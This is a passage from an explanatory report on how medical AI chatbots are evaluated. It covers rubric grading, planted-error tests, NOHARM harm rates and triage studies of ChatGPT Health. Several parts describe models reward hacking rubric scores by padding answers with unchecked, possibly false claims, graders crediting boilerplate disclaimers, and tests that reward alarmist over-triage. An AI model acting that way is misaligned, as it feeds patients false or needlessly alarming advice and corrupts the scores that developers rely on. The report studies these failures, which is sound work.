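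MedHELM, a suite of 121 medical tasks, gave a similar result with a jury of several language models. Agreement was measured by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree on every answer's score and close to 0 when their scores have little in common. Gumus reports a correlation of 0.47 between the jury and clinicians and 0.43 between clinicians. Borgohain and Mariathas suspect that the jury did slightly better because it was more consistent, not because its judgement was better. That seems right, since a jury averages out its members' quirks. Both figures are low, so matching the agreement between clinicians is a modest standard here.

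A grader that is reliable on average can still be unreliable for a single conversation. Hisada and colleagues compared nine grader configurations with verdicts that physicians had reached after settling their differences. The best grader, Qwen3.8-27B, differed from the physicians' score for a conversation by an average of 14 points out of 100, and GPT-6.1 Sol differed by 26. Individual physicians differed from each other by about 24. Using rubric grades to pick out individual dangerous replies is therefore likely to produce many mistakes.

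### What happens when the grader changes

Two graders that agree with physicians equally well can still differ in how strict they are. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench and had two graders mark the same answers. The table compares the results with the scores OpenAI published for the model at the same reasoning effort.

| Grader | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
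|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (published by OpenAI) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma gave a score 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's on the full set and 11.6 points higher on Hard. OpenAI graded a different set of answers, so the answers themselves could explain some of that gap. But the grader is the likelier cause, because the new answers were produced at low effort and Gemma still scored them above OpenAI's published result for high effort (57.6). Gemma and Qwen graded the same answers, and their scores differed by 9.4 points on the full set and 15.8 on Hard. For comparison, the scores of the five models in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card span only 2.5 points on HealthBench.

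Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for one conversation and stricter on the consensus criteria, so it gave a higher score on the full set and a lower one on Consensus. No fixed correction can make their scores comparable, so scores from different graders shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

Comparisons are safer when the same grader scores every system, but the choice of grader can still affect the result. In Gumus's test of agents that search the medical literature, a second grader agreed with the first on 94% of decisions. Most of the disagreements were over one penalty, for citing an irrelevant source, and they were enough to change the agents' ranking.

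Graders agree more often when the criteria are specific. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 88% of the HealthBench criteria written for individual conversations and 71% of the consensus criteria. It is easier to check whether a reply mentions the number to call than whether it is "appropriate".

### Planting errors in good answers

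All these comparisons test whether a grader applies the rubric as a physician would, not whether the rubric covers what could go wrong. Farrow and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, tested coverage by inserting a single clinical error into an answer and checking whether the answer's score fell.

The researchers started with answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to 500 HealthBench conversations, the HealthBench Professional tasks and the cases in LiveMedBench, a benchmark built from recent online consultations. They drew on earlier research to list 13 types of error, including wrong doses, missed contraindications (giving a drug to someone who shouldn't take it), invented studies, and advice that was too relaxed or too urgent. Two models decided which types could apply to each answer. A third then inserted an error with one small edit, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. A program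 checked the size of the edit, and another model checked that the error was present and could affect diagnosis or treatment.

Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, four medical students and a pharmacist, checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change diagnosis or management. The reviewers agreed on 81 of the 117 pairs. They disagreed mostly about four types of error, including invented evidence and overconfidence, which can mislead a reader without changing the treatment.

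Each benchmark's usual grader then marked the original and the altered answer separately. A comparison counts as a win for the rubric if the original scores higher, a tie if the scores are equal, and a loss if the altered answer scores higher. Farrow and colleagues summarised the results with a paired AUROC, which is the share of wins plus half the share of ties. For example, 30% wins, 60% ties and 10% losses give 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. A perfect rubric would get 1, while a rubric that always tied would get 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

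| Benchmark | Pairs | Original higher | Tie | Altered higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three. On HealthBench, the planted error lowered the score less than a third of the time, and the altered answer scored higher in about one pair in nine. Some of those losses for the unaltered answer are grading noise. When GPT-4.1 graded the same HealthBench answers again on another day, 13% of the pairs switched between win, tie and loss, though the overall result hardly changed.

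HealthBench Professional did worst, probably because its rubrics have only about two criteria per conversation, compared with eleven in the HealthBench sample. The benchmark may still rank the best models well, since a ranking depends on many differences between answers, not on one planted error. But a high score on it is very weak evidence that the answers are free of dangerous details.

Better graders helped only a little. On one set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, the paired AUROC was 0.608 with GPT-4.1, 0.619 with GLM 5.2 and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A majority vote of the three reached 0.638, lower than Gemini alone. A jury of models can't deduct points for an error that no criterion mentions.

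### Why wrong doses escape

Overall averages hide large differences between error types. Three language models voted on whether the rubric for each altered HealthBench answer had a question-specific criterion about what the error changed. The last column of the table gives the share of answers whose rubric had none.

| Planted error | Original higher | Tie | Paired AUROC | No relevant criterion |
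|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice not urgent enough (under-triage) | 72.8% | 23.6% | 0.846 | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 56.7% | 38.7% | 0.761 | 47% |
| Advice too urgent (over-triage) | 46.6% | 41.8% | 0.675 | 47% |
| Omission | 33.6% | 55.8% | 0.615 | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 0.593 | 41% |
| Overgeneralisation | 20.3% | 69.7% | 0.552 | 64% |
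| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 0.541 | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 17.8% | 72.6% | 0.541 | 79% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 19.0% | 66.8% | 0.524 | 80% |
| Wrong threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 0.518 | 88% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 0.516 | 95% |

(The thirteenth type, failing to ask for information, had only six pairs on HealthBench, too few to interpret.)

The chest-pain rubric shows why. A physician who reads the wife's message sees at once that urgency is the main issue, and gives 10 of the 25 points to calling an ambulance. If someone changes "call an ambulance now" to "see how he feels in an hour", the reply loses those points. The reply might also suggest that he chew 300 mg of aspirin if he can safely take it. If a planted error changes the dose to 3,000 mg, the score stays the same, because the aspirin criterion covers only whether the reply checks that he can take it,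 and it still does.

For the rubric to catch the wrong dose, the physician would have had to guess that a reply might mention aspirin and write down the correct amount. A reply can mention dozens of drugs, doses and thresholds, and nobody can list them all in advance. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that rubrics missed most often, although the Oxford reviewers had no doubt that such errors matter.

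Even with a relevant criterion, grading often missed the error. When Farrow and colleagues examined criteria one at a time, those about the drug in question had a paired AUROC of only 0.62 for wrong doses. A criterion that names the drug without giving the dose isn't enough to catch the error. Longer rubrics produced fewer ties, but the extra criteria were about as likely to give the higher score to the altered answer as to the original.

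One limit of the experiment is that it used planted errors, not natural ones. The editing model had to make one small change to an otherwise good answer, while a model that gets a dose wrong by itself may also get other parts of the case wrong and lose points there. Nobody had checked that o3's original answers were free of errors, so some pairs may compare an answer with one mistake to an answer with two. The study also measures how well rubric grading detects errors, not how often models make them. If a model almost never got a dose wrong, the missing criteria would matter much less.

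### Adding criteria and checking claims

One remedy is to tell the grader what to look for. Farrow and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a criterion for each error type, such as whether the answer cites a fictional study. It then detected 91% of the invented evidence and 86% of the advice that was too urgent, but still found only 44% of the advice that was not urgent enough, 31% of the wrong doses and 2% of the omissions.

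The 91% is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4.1 seems to have been reacting to unfamiliar studies more than detecting invented ones. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 flagged 29 of them as invented, in one case because 2026 was "in the future". It also flagged eight of ten real studies from before 2024.

The other remedy is to look up the facts with a simple fact-checker, which the team built. It splits an answer into separate claims, about 32 on average, searches Google for each and checks whether the results support it. The team tested it on 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. It extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors. It did relatively well on wrong doses, which rubrics rarely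 catch.

The fact-checker also flagged the original answers in 55.3% of the pairs. If half of a set of answers contained a planted error, about 58% of the flagged answers would be ones with an error. Some of the flags on original answers may have been correct, since o3 makes mistakes too, but nobody checked those flags. A search limited to reliable medical sources might do better. Farrow and colleagues considered a more thorough checker of this kind, but it produced about 170 claims per answer and was too expensive for them to run. For now, the fact-checker is more useful for choosing which answers a clinician should read than for producing a score.

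### Rubric scores as training rewards

Developers can also use rubrics to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenRubrics and RubricHub, which both generate rubrics automatically, report higher HealthBench scores after this kind of training.

A rubric's blind spots have a larger effect when it is used for training. An error that no criterion covers makes one benchmark score too high, but in training the model gets no signal to avoid that error and may even learn to risk making it. Suppose an extra sentence has a one-in-five chance of earning 5 points and a one-in-five chance of being false, and the rubric penalizes only one in ten false sentences, by 8 points. On average, the sentence gains 1 point and loses 0.16, so training would encourage the model to add such sentences even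 though a fifth of them are false.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that HealthBench answers became two-thirds longer during training. Farrow and colleagues cite it as a demonstration that rubric rewards can make answers more complete but less factual. This is a single demonstration, and it doesn't show how large the effect is in the models the public uses.

Models can also learn to write long, complete answers without rubric rewards. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained six models to imitate answers from gpt-oss-120b instead. In four of the six, completeness on HealthBench rose by 19 to 32 points and accuracy by only 4 to 7. The answers also became much longer, and adjusting for length removed about half of the overall gain. So completeness seems to be the easiest part of a rubric score to raise, whatever the training method. A developer that trains on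 rubrics should check factual accuracy by some other means, because the score can rise while the answers become less accurate.

### A rubric in another country

HealthBench's physicians have practised in 60 countries, but a physician who writes a criterion usually has one health system in mind. Emergency numbers, brand names, guidelines and insurance rules differ between countries. To find out how much this matters, Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench consultations with patients and other lay users for Japan.

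GPT-5.5 first translated the conversations and rubrics, then searched Japanese sources and proposed changes. A Japanese specialist accepted or revised each proposal, two other physicians reviewed the result, and the research team settled the remaining questions. The final version has 1,022 criteria. The researchers tested 18 models on both this version and the plain translation.

The ranking of the models hardly changed between the two versions. About 91% of pairs of models stayed in the same order (Kendall's tau was 0.817), and the average score rose by only 2.7 points out of 100. Someone who only wants to know which model is better could probably use the translation.

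Individual verdicts were much less stable. In 44 of the consultations, the conversation was the same in both versions, so the researchers could grade identical replies with both rubrics. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose text they had modified, and on 25.5% of the criteria adapted specifically to Japan. Some of this change is noise, because verdicts also changed on 7.3% of the criteria that were the same in both versions.

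One of the consultations happened to be about acute chest pain. The original came from Brazil, and its translated rubric gave 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly advised calling 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not driving. It scored 51 out of 100 on the translated rubric and 84 on the Japanese one. Across all 18 models, none of the 54 replies met the translated criterion, while 48 met the adapted one. (The other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department but didn't give the number.)

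This example also helps explain why the ranking was so stable. When a criterion is wrong for the country, every model loses the same points, so their order doesn't change. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that a rubric's grades are correct.

The Japanese physicians also found faults unrelated to Japan. More than a third of the problems corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for first aid that was desirable. Another rubric awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for advising the user to stop a medicine, so no reply could get full marks. Such faults lower the highest score a model can reach, which is another reason to doubt that all the points missing from a score near 58 reflect bad answers.

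The 79 consultations aren't a random sample of HealthBench, so the share of faulty rubrics in the whole benchmark could be higher or lower. The original rubrics may also fit other countries better or worse than they fit Japan. But adapting a rubric takes fairly little work. The plan allowed the physicians an hour per consultation, and they had to rewrite only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch.

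## Tests of harm, urgency and excessive caution

A rubric score averages good and bad replies, so a high average can hide dangerous ones. Researchers therefore also test safety directly, but they use "safety" to mean three different abilities.

Some tests check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, such as one for help forging an opioid prescription. An early example is MedSafetyBench (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a test that uses "overtly dangerous prompts". The man with "indigestion" isn't asking for anything dangerous, so a model could pass such a test and still tell him to take an antacid.

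Wu and colleagues' NOHARM benchmark checks whether the answer to a legitimate medical question contains harmful advice or omits something the patient needs. Triage tests check whether a model judges urgency correctly, as does HealthBench's emergency theme. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known triage test of a consumer product.

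A model that does well on one kind of test may do badly on another. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of dangerous requests. But on NOHARM, doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for the advice of any model in the study.

### How NOHARM defines harm

NOHARM's cases come from electronic consultations, in which a primary care physician sends a specialist a written question about a patient and the specialist answers from the records. Wu and colleagues started with 4,356 of these from Stanford Health Care from 2023 and 2024. Three physicians read random samples from ten specialties and picked 149 that were detailed and clinically significant enough to use. They then changed ages, lab values and other incidental details so that nobody could identify the patients.

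Each case stayed in the set only if all the specialists who reviewed it approved both the case and its recommended answer. In 61% of cases, they first made small changes to the recommendations or added missing facts. The final set has 100 cases, ten per specialty. Each case also has ten variants with altered details that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

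The researchers asked eight language models for both good and bad actions in each case, to find out what a model might recommend. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | The model should recommend it | Leaving it out (omission) | Mild, moderate, severe |
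| 4, 5, 6 | Uncertain | Nothing | None |
| 3, 2, 1 | The model should not recommend it | Recommending it (commission) | Mild, moderate, severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it drops to a lower level. In the chest-pain case, "call an ambulance" would surely get three 9s and "take an antacid and wait" three 1s, so the "heartburn" reply would contain a severe error of each kind.

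In one of the real cases, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the grader found no errors in its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent a reaction.

Two Gemini models grade each answer by splitting it into separate actions and matching them to the list. They agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.78). Agreement was much higher than on HealthBench's consensus criteria, probably because the graders only have to check whether an answer recommends a particular action, and specialists had already judged how harmful that action was.

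### Rates of potentially severe harm

The current version of the study, from July 2026, covers 20 recent language models and four AI tools for clinicians that search medical sources before answering. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) lists the share of cases in which each system's advice could have caused severe harm. The table shows some of these results.

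| System | Developer | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA (clinical tool) | AMBOSS | 2.9% |
| OpenEvidence (clinical tool) | OpenEvidence | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 9.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 13.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | Google | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 14.8% |
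| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 19.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 24.6% |
| Doing nothing | none | 37% |

The list predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Small differences between models on it mean little, because the 11 versions of a case tend to give similar results. Wu and colleagues put the correlation within a case between 0.5 and 0.85, so the 1,100 tasks give only as much information as about 115 to 185 independent ones. GPT-5.5's rate therefore has a margin of error of roughly four or five points either way, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily be due to chance.

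More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the grader is strict and often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it. Many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a model may leave out because the physician asked about something else. The general models did better when the prompt asked for a complete plan, so part of the omission rate is due to how the physician worded the question rather than to gaps in the models' medical knowledge.

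The harm from an omission also depends on who reads the answer. A physician who asks a narrow question about a drug already knows to arrange a follow-up appointment, but a patient may not. Omissions could therefore do more harm in a public chatbot than in the setting NOHARM simulates.

In a separate part of the study, 101 physicians who were not specialists in the subject each wrote plans for six cases. They had no AI for two of the cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for the other two. AI assistance improved their plans, but the plans still scored lower than those of many models working alone. The physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own or GPT-5.4's.

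### Harm rates and other benchmark scores

Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy benchmarks can't replace measuring harm directly, but don't report a correlation between the two. A rough comparison is possible for five models, because OpenAI has published their scores on HealthBench Professional.

| Model | HealthBench Professional | Potential for severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 9.0% |
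| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | 15.6% |

In nine of the ten pairs, the model with the higher score also has the lower harm rate, and in the remaining pair the models differ by 0.1 points. This suggests that the two tests measure much the same thing, which is plausible because both consist largely of physicians' questions. But the comparison covers only five models, three of them from one company, and the scores come from more than one report.

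A good ranking on one test also doesn't mean a model's harm rate is low. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost nine points higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, yet their harm rates are practically the same. Exam scores are even less reassuring. The largest MedGemma text model scored 87.7% on MedQA, but MedGemma 27B's advice on NOHARM could have caused severe harm in about one case in seven.

### Whose questions NOHARM asks

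NOHARM's cases are questions that physicians wrote to specialists, so they do not represent what patients ask. Each physician had examined the patient and ordered tests, and chose which facts to include. Wu and colleagues describe the cases as mostly low in urgency but perplexing, since primary care physicians send specialists the problems they can't easily solve. Someone who asks a chatbot about a cold or a lab result usually has an easier problem but describes it less well.

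Klaus and MacCarthy find the results even more alarming for the public, because lay users lack the expertise to interpret an answer. Their worry is reasonable, but 8.9% is not an estimate of the rate in public use. That rate could be lower because most questions are easier, or higher because people leave out important facts. Wu and colleagues warn that their figures describe the selected cases "rather than real-world clinical event rates".

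### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it from 9 to 11 January. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results and vital signs. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to assign the correct level of urgency to each of the 60 versions. Half were "clear" cases with only one correct level, and the other half had two neighbouring levels that were acceptable.

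The researchers ran each vignette 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion on the symptoms. This gave 960 responses. They instructed ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels and not to ask questions. The table shows the results for the clear cases.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Wrong |
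|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8%, all too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6%, all not urgent enough |

The 51.6% rate of under-triage in emergencies, which made headlines, comes from 33 of 64 ChatGPT Health responses to two scenarios. Of the 33 errors, 28 came from one scenario, an asthma attack in a man who had used his inhaler four times without relief. The other five were among 32 responses to a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. In its explanation for the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified an early sign of failing breathing but then added that the man could still speak in full sentences.

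After peer reviewers questioned how few emergencies the study included, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. ChatGPT Health did not under-triage any of them in 128 responses. Including these responses would lower the overall under-triage rate for emergencies from 51.6% to 17%. The rate depends so heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose that neither figure is an estimate of how often the product misses emergencies.

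The over-triage rate has a similar problem. ChatGPT Health sent none of the home-care cases to an emergency department, and in most of its errors it suggested a scheduled appointment. Of the 83 errors, 61 were in the versions without test results. For a sore throat with a slight fever, it never over-triaged when the vignette included a negative strep test, but did so in 13 of 16 responses when the test was missing. Seeing a doctor to rule out strep throat is a reasonable suggestion for someone who hasn't had the test.

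In cases with two acceptable levels of urgency, the share of responses that changed level rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when the prompt included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" or a false alarm. Most of the new answers were still acceptable, but a false reassurance could matter much more in a case where the lower level is dangerous. This result is the most relevant to the man with "indigestion" because he has already reassured himself.

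### Replies from OpenAI and other researchers

An OpenAI spokesperson called the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). In Medical Economics, the company said that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access. Alex Ruani, who studies health misinformation at University College London, called the results "unbelievably dangerous" in Digital Health News' *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*.

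Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, because their vignettes are clear and complete while real users leave things out. OpenAI objects that a chatbot can ask for what is missing. Both effects are plausible, but a test in which the chatbot can't ask questions can't show which is larger.

In the *Peer Review File* published with the study, one of the journal's reviewers pointed out that changing a patient's race or sex hardly affected the answers, so the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests. Another thought that people in a true emergency were more likely to call an ambulance than to consult ChatGPT Health. The researchers replied that some people will consult it anyway, and that even rare failures can do harm at a large scale.

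Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how the prompt affects models' triage answers. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the 60 original vignettes, without the variations in race and other factors. They compared the original wording with a version in the words a patient would use, and compared requiring a letter as the answer with letting the model answer in its own words. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted all the free-text answers into letters.

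| Wording | Answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's language | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's language | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy changed little, but under-triage of the emergencies ranged from about 17% to 50%. All the under-triaged answers in the patient's language and free text recommended same-day care. For ketoacidosis, a typical answer told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take any. The four-level scale has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so the grading models put such answers in the less urgent category.

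In an earlier experiment with their own asthma scenario, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Both Claude models got all 25 right in both formats. So neither format is reliably stricter, and a triage rate from a single format is weak evidence of what a model would tell a patient.

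The reply has limits too. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, and one of them was the clinician who judged most of the sampled answers safe. The asthma case that gave only symptoms remained a problem in every format, although the same clinician doubted that it needed the emergency department. The original study is therefore good evidence that, by its authors' standard, ChatGPT Health gave too little weight to a worsening asthma attack, but weak evidence about emergencies in general.

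Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is one where the model can ask questions and receive answers written in advance. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of triage advice for patients, partly fills this gap by testing models at successive stages of a patient's account.

### An audit with leading questions

Experts can also judge chatbots' answers directly, without a triage scale or a rubric for each question. In an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put ten questions in each of five subjects (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance) to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Two experts per subject rated the answers and found 49.6% problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay (2026).

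According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the researchers designed the questions to resemble common health questions and misinformation, but also to push the chatbots towards misinformation or advice that contradicts medical standards. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses. But the questions were not a sample of what people ask, so the results can't show that half of all health answers are bad, although the headlines suggested this. The New Daily (2026) noted that neutral questions would probably have produced fewer errors.

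The audit is also old for this field, because the researchers used the free versions available in February 2025. A Penn State study that used everyday questions from general users found an accuracy of nearly 76%. The two figures are hard to compare because the models and marking differed, but the choice of questions probably explains some of the gap.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

A triage system can miss an emergency or raise a false alarm, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Its sensitivity is the share of emergencies it recognises, and its specificity is the share of non-emergencies for which it raises no alarm.

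Suppose 1,000 people describe symptoms to a chatbot and 20 of them have an emergency. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, the chatbot catches 19 emergencies and misses one. It also sends 98 of the other 980 people to hospital unnecessarily. Only 19 of the 117 people it sends to hospital, or 16%, have an emergency. The table compares this chatbot with three other hypothetical chatbots.

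| Chatbot | Emergencies caught | Missed | False alarms | Correct, all 1,000 | Correct, emergencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 19 | 1 | 98 | 90.1% | 95% |
| More cautious (100% and 70%) | 20 | 0 | 294 | 70.6% | 100% |
| Always says to call an ambulance | 20 | 0 | 980 | 2.0% | 100% |
| Never says to call an ambulance | 0 | 20 | 0 | 98.0% | 0% |

The more cautious chatbot catches one more emergency but raises 196 extra false alarms. Many people would accept that tradeoff if the missed patient would have died, but false alarms also do harm. They waste patients' time and money, fill emergency departments that other people need, and may lead users to ignore the next warning. In one study described in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, 60% of the users who received overly urgent advice intended to follow it.

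The balance also depends on how common emergencies are. If only two of the 1,000 people had an emergency, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 100 false alarms for every two emergencies caught. Test sets usually contain far more emergencies than ordinary use does, so a false-alarm rate that looks tolerable in a test could be a serious nuisance in a product.

Older symptom checkers, which guided users through fixed questions, over-triaged in 34.2% of evaluations and under-triaged in 9.2%, according to *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*. Language models can also lean towards caution. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), GPT-4o-mini with 12 examples in its prompt identified 98.4% of the urgent cases, more than any other set-up, but it was not among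 the most accurate overall.

A better model can reduce both under-triage and over-triage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases and over-triaged 5.3%, while Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% and over-triaged 7.3%. Reports should give both rates because a new model that misses fewer emergencies may be better at recognising them or may just label more cases as urgent, and readers need the over-triage rate to tell which.

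Testers can make the trade-off between under-triage and over-triage explicit by setting limits in advance. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* set limits of 5% for under-triage of urgent cases and 30% for over-triage, and required the whole 95% interval to stay below each limit. The system passed on over-triage, at 11.0% of cases, but failed on under-triage, at 6.9% of urgent cases. Unlike a single accuracy figure, the limits show how many false alarms the researchers would accept.

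### How tests can reward caution

A chatbot that always says to call an ambulance would get a perfect score on a test made only of emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) points out that over-triage is impossible in such a test, because nothing is more urgent than the highest level. Adding cases that look alarming but aren't emergencies, along with plainly harmless ones, solves this problem. Averaging sensitivity and specificity also helps, because a chatbot that always recommends an ambulance and one that never does then both score 50%.

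Rubrics can have the same bias in a weaker form. In Farrow and colleagues' experiment, HealthBench scores fell more often when the advice was not urgent enough than when it was too urgent. Training a model on such scores might well make it more alarmist than its users need. NOHARM counts an unnecessary trip to the emergency department as an error if it could harm the patient, but its physicians ignored the costs to the health system.

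Disclaimers can earn credit in a similar way. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising the user to seek medical care if necessary. A chatbot might tell the man that he probably has indigestion, recommend an antacid and add, "I'm not a doctor. If you are concerned, please consult a healthcare professional." A lenient grader would award the points. But the man is not concerned, because he thinks he has indigestion, and the disclaimer gives him no reason to become concerned.

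A useful warning is specific to the case. "Call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm or you start sweating" tells someone with chest pain what to look for, and they might realise that it has already happened. A general disclaimer would suit a question about dandruff just as well. If a chatbot adds it to every answer, then as a signal of an emergency it has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Graders can check whether the same sentence appears in the model's replies to harmless complaints. If it does, it shouldn't count as evidence that the model recognised an emergency.

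Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people use a chatbot for triage even when a disclaimer says it isn't meant for diagnosis. Users also can't rely on a chatbot to report uncertainty. In the psychiatric triage study, the chatbots reported high confidence in their answers for all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a developer tests 500 prompts and finds no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

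(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately *p* = 3/*n*.

If a model fails on none of 500 test prompts, the developer can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than 0.6% of prompts of this kind, but can't claim that it never fails. In one small study from the review of primary care tools, 14 of 126 assessments were not urgent enough, but none of the 14 involved life-threatening symptoms. That is encouraging, but the true rate of dangerous misses could still be as high as about 2.4%.

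The formula assumes that every prompt is an independent test. ChatGPT Health had no failures in 128 responses to textbook emergencies, which would give a limit of 2.3%, but those responses covered only four conditions. If each condition counts as one test, the limit is 53%. The study provides convincing evidence that ChatGPT Health recognised those four conditions, but very little evidence about other emergencies.

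It also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If the grader detects only half, a clean result on 500 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of 1.2%. This matters for errors that rubrics often miss, such as wrong doses.

Axios reports that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. If each asked one question of the kind tested, a failure rate of 0.6% would mean 240,000 dangerous answers a day. If only one in 50 did, it would mean 4,800. These figures are upper limits, and the true number could be far lower or even zero. To lower the limit on the failure rate to one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 independent prompts, with every answer checked and none found dangerous.

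## Simulated patients and long conversations

A dynamic multi-turn test lets the model ask questions, which ChatGPT Health could not do in Ramaswamy and colleagues' triage test. A simulated user, usually another language model, responds to each reply, so the course of the conversation depends on what the tested model says.

### How a simulated consultation works

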